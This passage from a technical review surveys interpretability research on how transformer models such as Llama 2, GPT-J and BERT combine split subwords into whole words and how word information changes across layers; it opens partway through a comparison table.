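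| Learned vector for each position | 5 | 6–11 | 9–15 | 12–18 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi both make the distance between two subwords directly available to attention. A model with a learned vector for each position has to compute that distance, and Busigin and Pinter suggest that this takes more layers. They have not tested that explanation, and twelve models are a small sample in which other differences could matter. A comparison of GPT-J and GPT-Neo does support it. The two have the same type of tokenizer and training text, but GPT-J, with rotary encoding, reaches the threshold at layer 2, and GPT-Neo, with learned positions, reaches it at layer 6. GPT-J is also several times larger, though size doesn't separate the two groups across the twelve models.

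The study's main limit is that every word in it has its own vocabulary entry. Llama 2 learned about "poor" mainly from the intact entry, and probably seldom received it as "po" and "or". BERT, by contrast, always receives "finalize" as the same two subwords and has no intact version to rebuild. The experiment shows how an unusual split can lead to a representation that the model already has. Busigin and Pinter say it remains open whether naturally split words work the same way.

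### What happens to the word after it is assembled

Once a decoder has assembled a word, it has to predict what follows. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects meaning in context. For pairs of sentences that share a word, the researchers used the cosine between the word's two hidden states to decide whether it has the same meaning in both. Guessing would be right half the time.

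Llama 2 is at a disadvantage here because it processes text from left to right. In "the bank of the river", it has only "the" as context for "bank". Liu and colleagues therefore also gave it each sentence twice in a row and took the word's hidden state from the second copy, when the model had already processed the whole sentence.

| Model and input | Best accuracy | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence once | 63.6% | 11 of 32 |
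| Llama 2, sentence twice | 68.1% | 8 of 32 |
| BERT Large, sentence once | 71.0% | 22 of 24 |

Llama 2 does best about a quarter of the way up its layers, and BERT Large does best near the top. Liu and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's lower layers encode word meaning and its upper layers predict the next word. The hidden state of the word just before the target also became more informative about the target's meaning in higher layers, which fits their conclusion because the model predicts the target from that position.

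Information about the word may partly recover in later layers, though. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the input subword at each layer of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. Scores on several tests of sentence meaning also dipped in the middle layers, so the loss of word identity there did not coincide with a gain in how well the models captured sentence meaning.

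One of their models, a version of Gemma 3 modified to read in both directions, showed a similar dip, so left-to-right reading can't be the whole cause.

An older paper, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019), isolates the effect of the training task by comparing models with the same design and training text that differed only in what they had to predict. It estimates how much information each layer's hidden states carry about the input subword, using the 1,000 most frequent subwords. This information declined steadily across the layers in models that predicted the next subword. In models that filled in blanks, as BERT does, it declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

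Li and Subramani's probes show no such recovery in BERT, but the results cover only five depths, and a linear probe can miss information that is still there. Tests by Elazar and colleagues suggest that the information remains, since BERT's own prediction step could still identify nearly all visible words at the top layer.

### What carries over to BERT

Attention and the feed-forward step probably have the same separate roles in BERT as in newer models, because only attention can move information between BERT's subwords. Attention heads that join subwords also don't require left-to-right processing. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers first found these heads in the encoders of translation models, which process text in both directions, as BERT does.

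BERT probably does not assemble a split word at the same position as newer models do. Both "final" and "##ize" can represent "finalize", and neither has to hold all of it. BERT's training may even work against merging them completely, because the top layer has to predict "final" at one position and "##ize" at the next. This is a reason to average a split word's subwords in BERT, as Vulić and colleagues did, instead of taking only the last one.

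The results on depth do not clearly predict how many layers BERT needs to assemble a split word. BERT has a learned vector for each position, like the slower group of decoders, which needed 6 to 11 layers for two subwords. The same number of layers would reach the upper half of BERT Base, which would contradict the claim that the lower layers supply the meanings of split words. But those decoders have 24 to 48 layers, so they needed 17% to 34% of their depth. The same share of BERT Base would end at about layers 2 to 4 of 12, which would fit the claim. The late improvement of split words in the tests by Garí Soler and colleagues favors slower assembly, but most of those words were rare.

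The shift toward predicting the next word doesn't apply to BERT. Decoder results such as those of Liu and colleagues therefore don't support the view that BERT's lower layers hold word meaning, even though they seem consistent with it.

As of December 2026, no study appears to have repeated the main detokenization experiments on BERT or on ModernBERT, a newer encoder with rotary position encoding. The closest study, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023), measured how much each subword contributes to the vector of every other subword, before and after the feed-forward step. An increase for "final" and "##ize", for example, would mean the step strengthens the influence of one on the other.

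In BERT Base, the pairs with the largest increases included subwords of the same word, especially in the early layers. The effect correlated only weakly (.06 to .14) with how often two subwords occur together. This suggests that BERT's feed-forward steps, like Llama 2's, help combine the parts of a word. However, one researcher sorted the pairs by hand and looked only at the top 50 in each layer.

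The rest of each layer also undid much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypassed the feed-forward step was more than twice as long as the step's output, so adding the two diluted the effect. The normalization that followed then shrank the few dimensions that carried most of the effect. The dilution was weaker in layers 10 and 11. Kobayashi and colleagues did not test whether the combined vectors come closer to the meaning of the whole word, or whether this happens in earlier layers for frequent words such as "finalize" than for rare ones.
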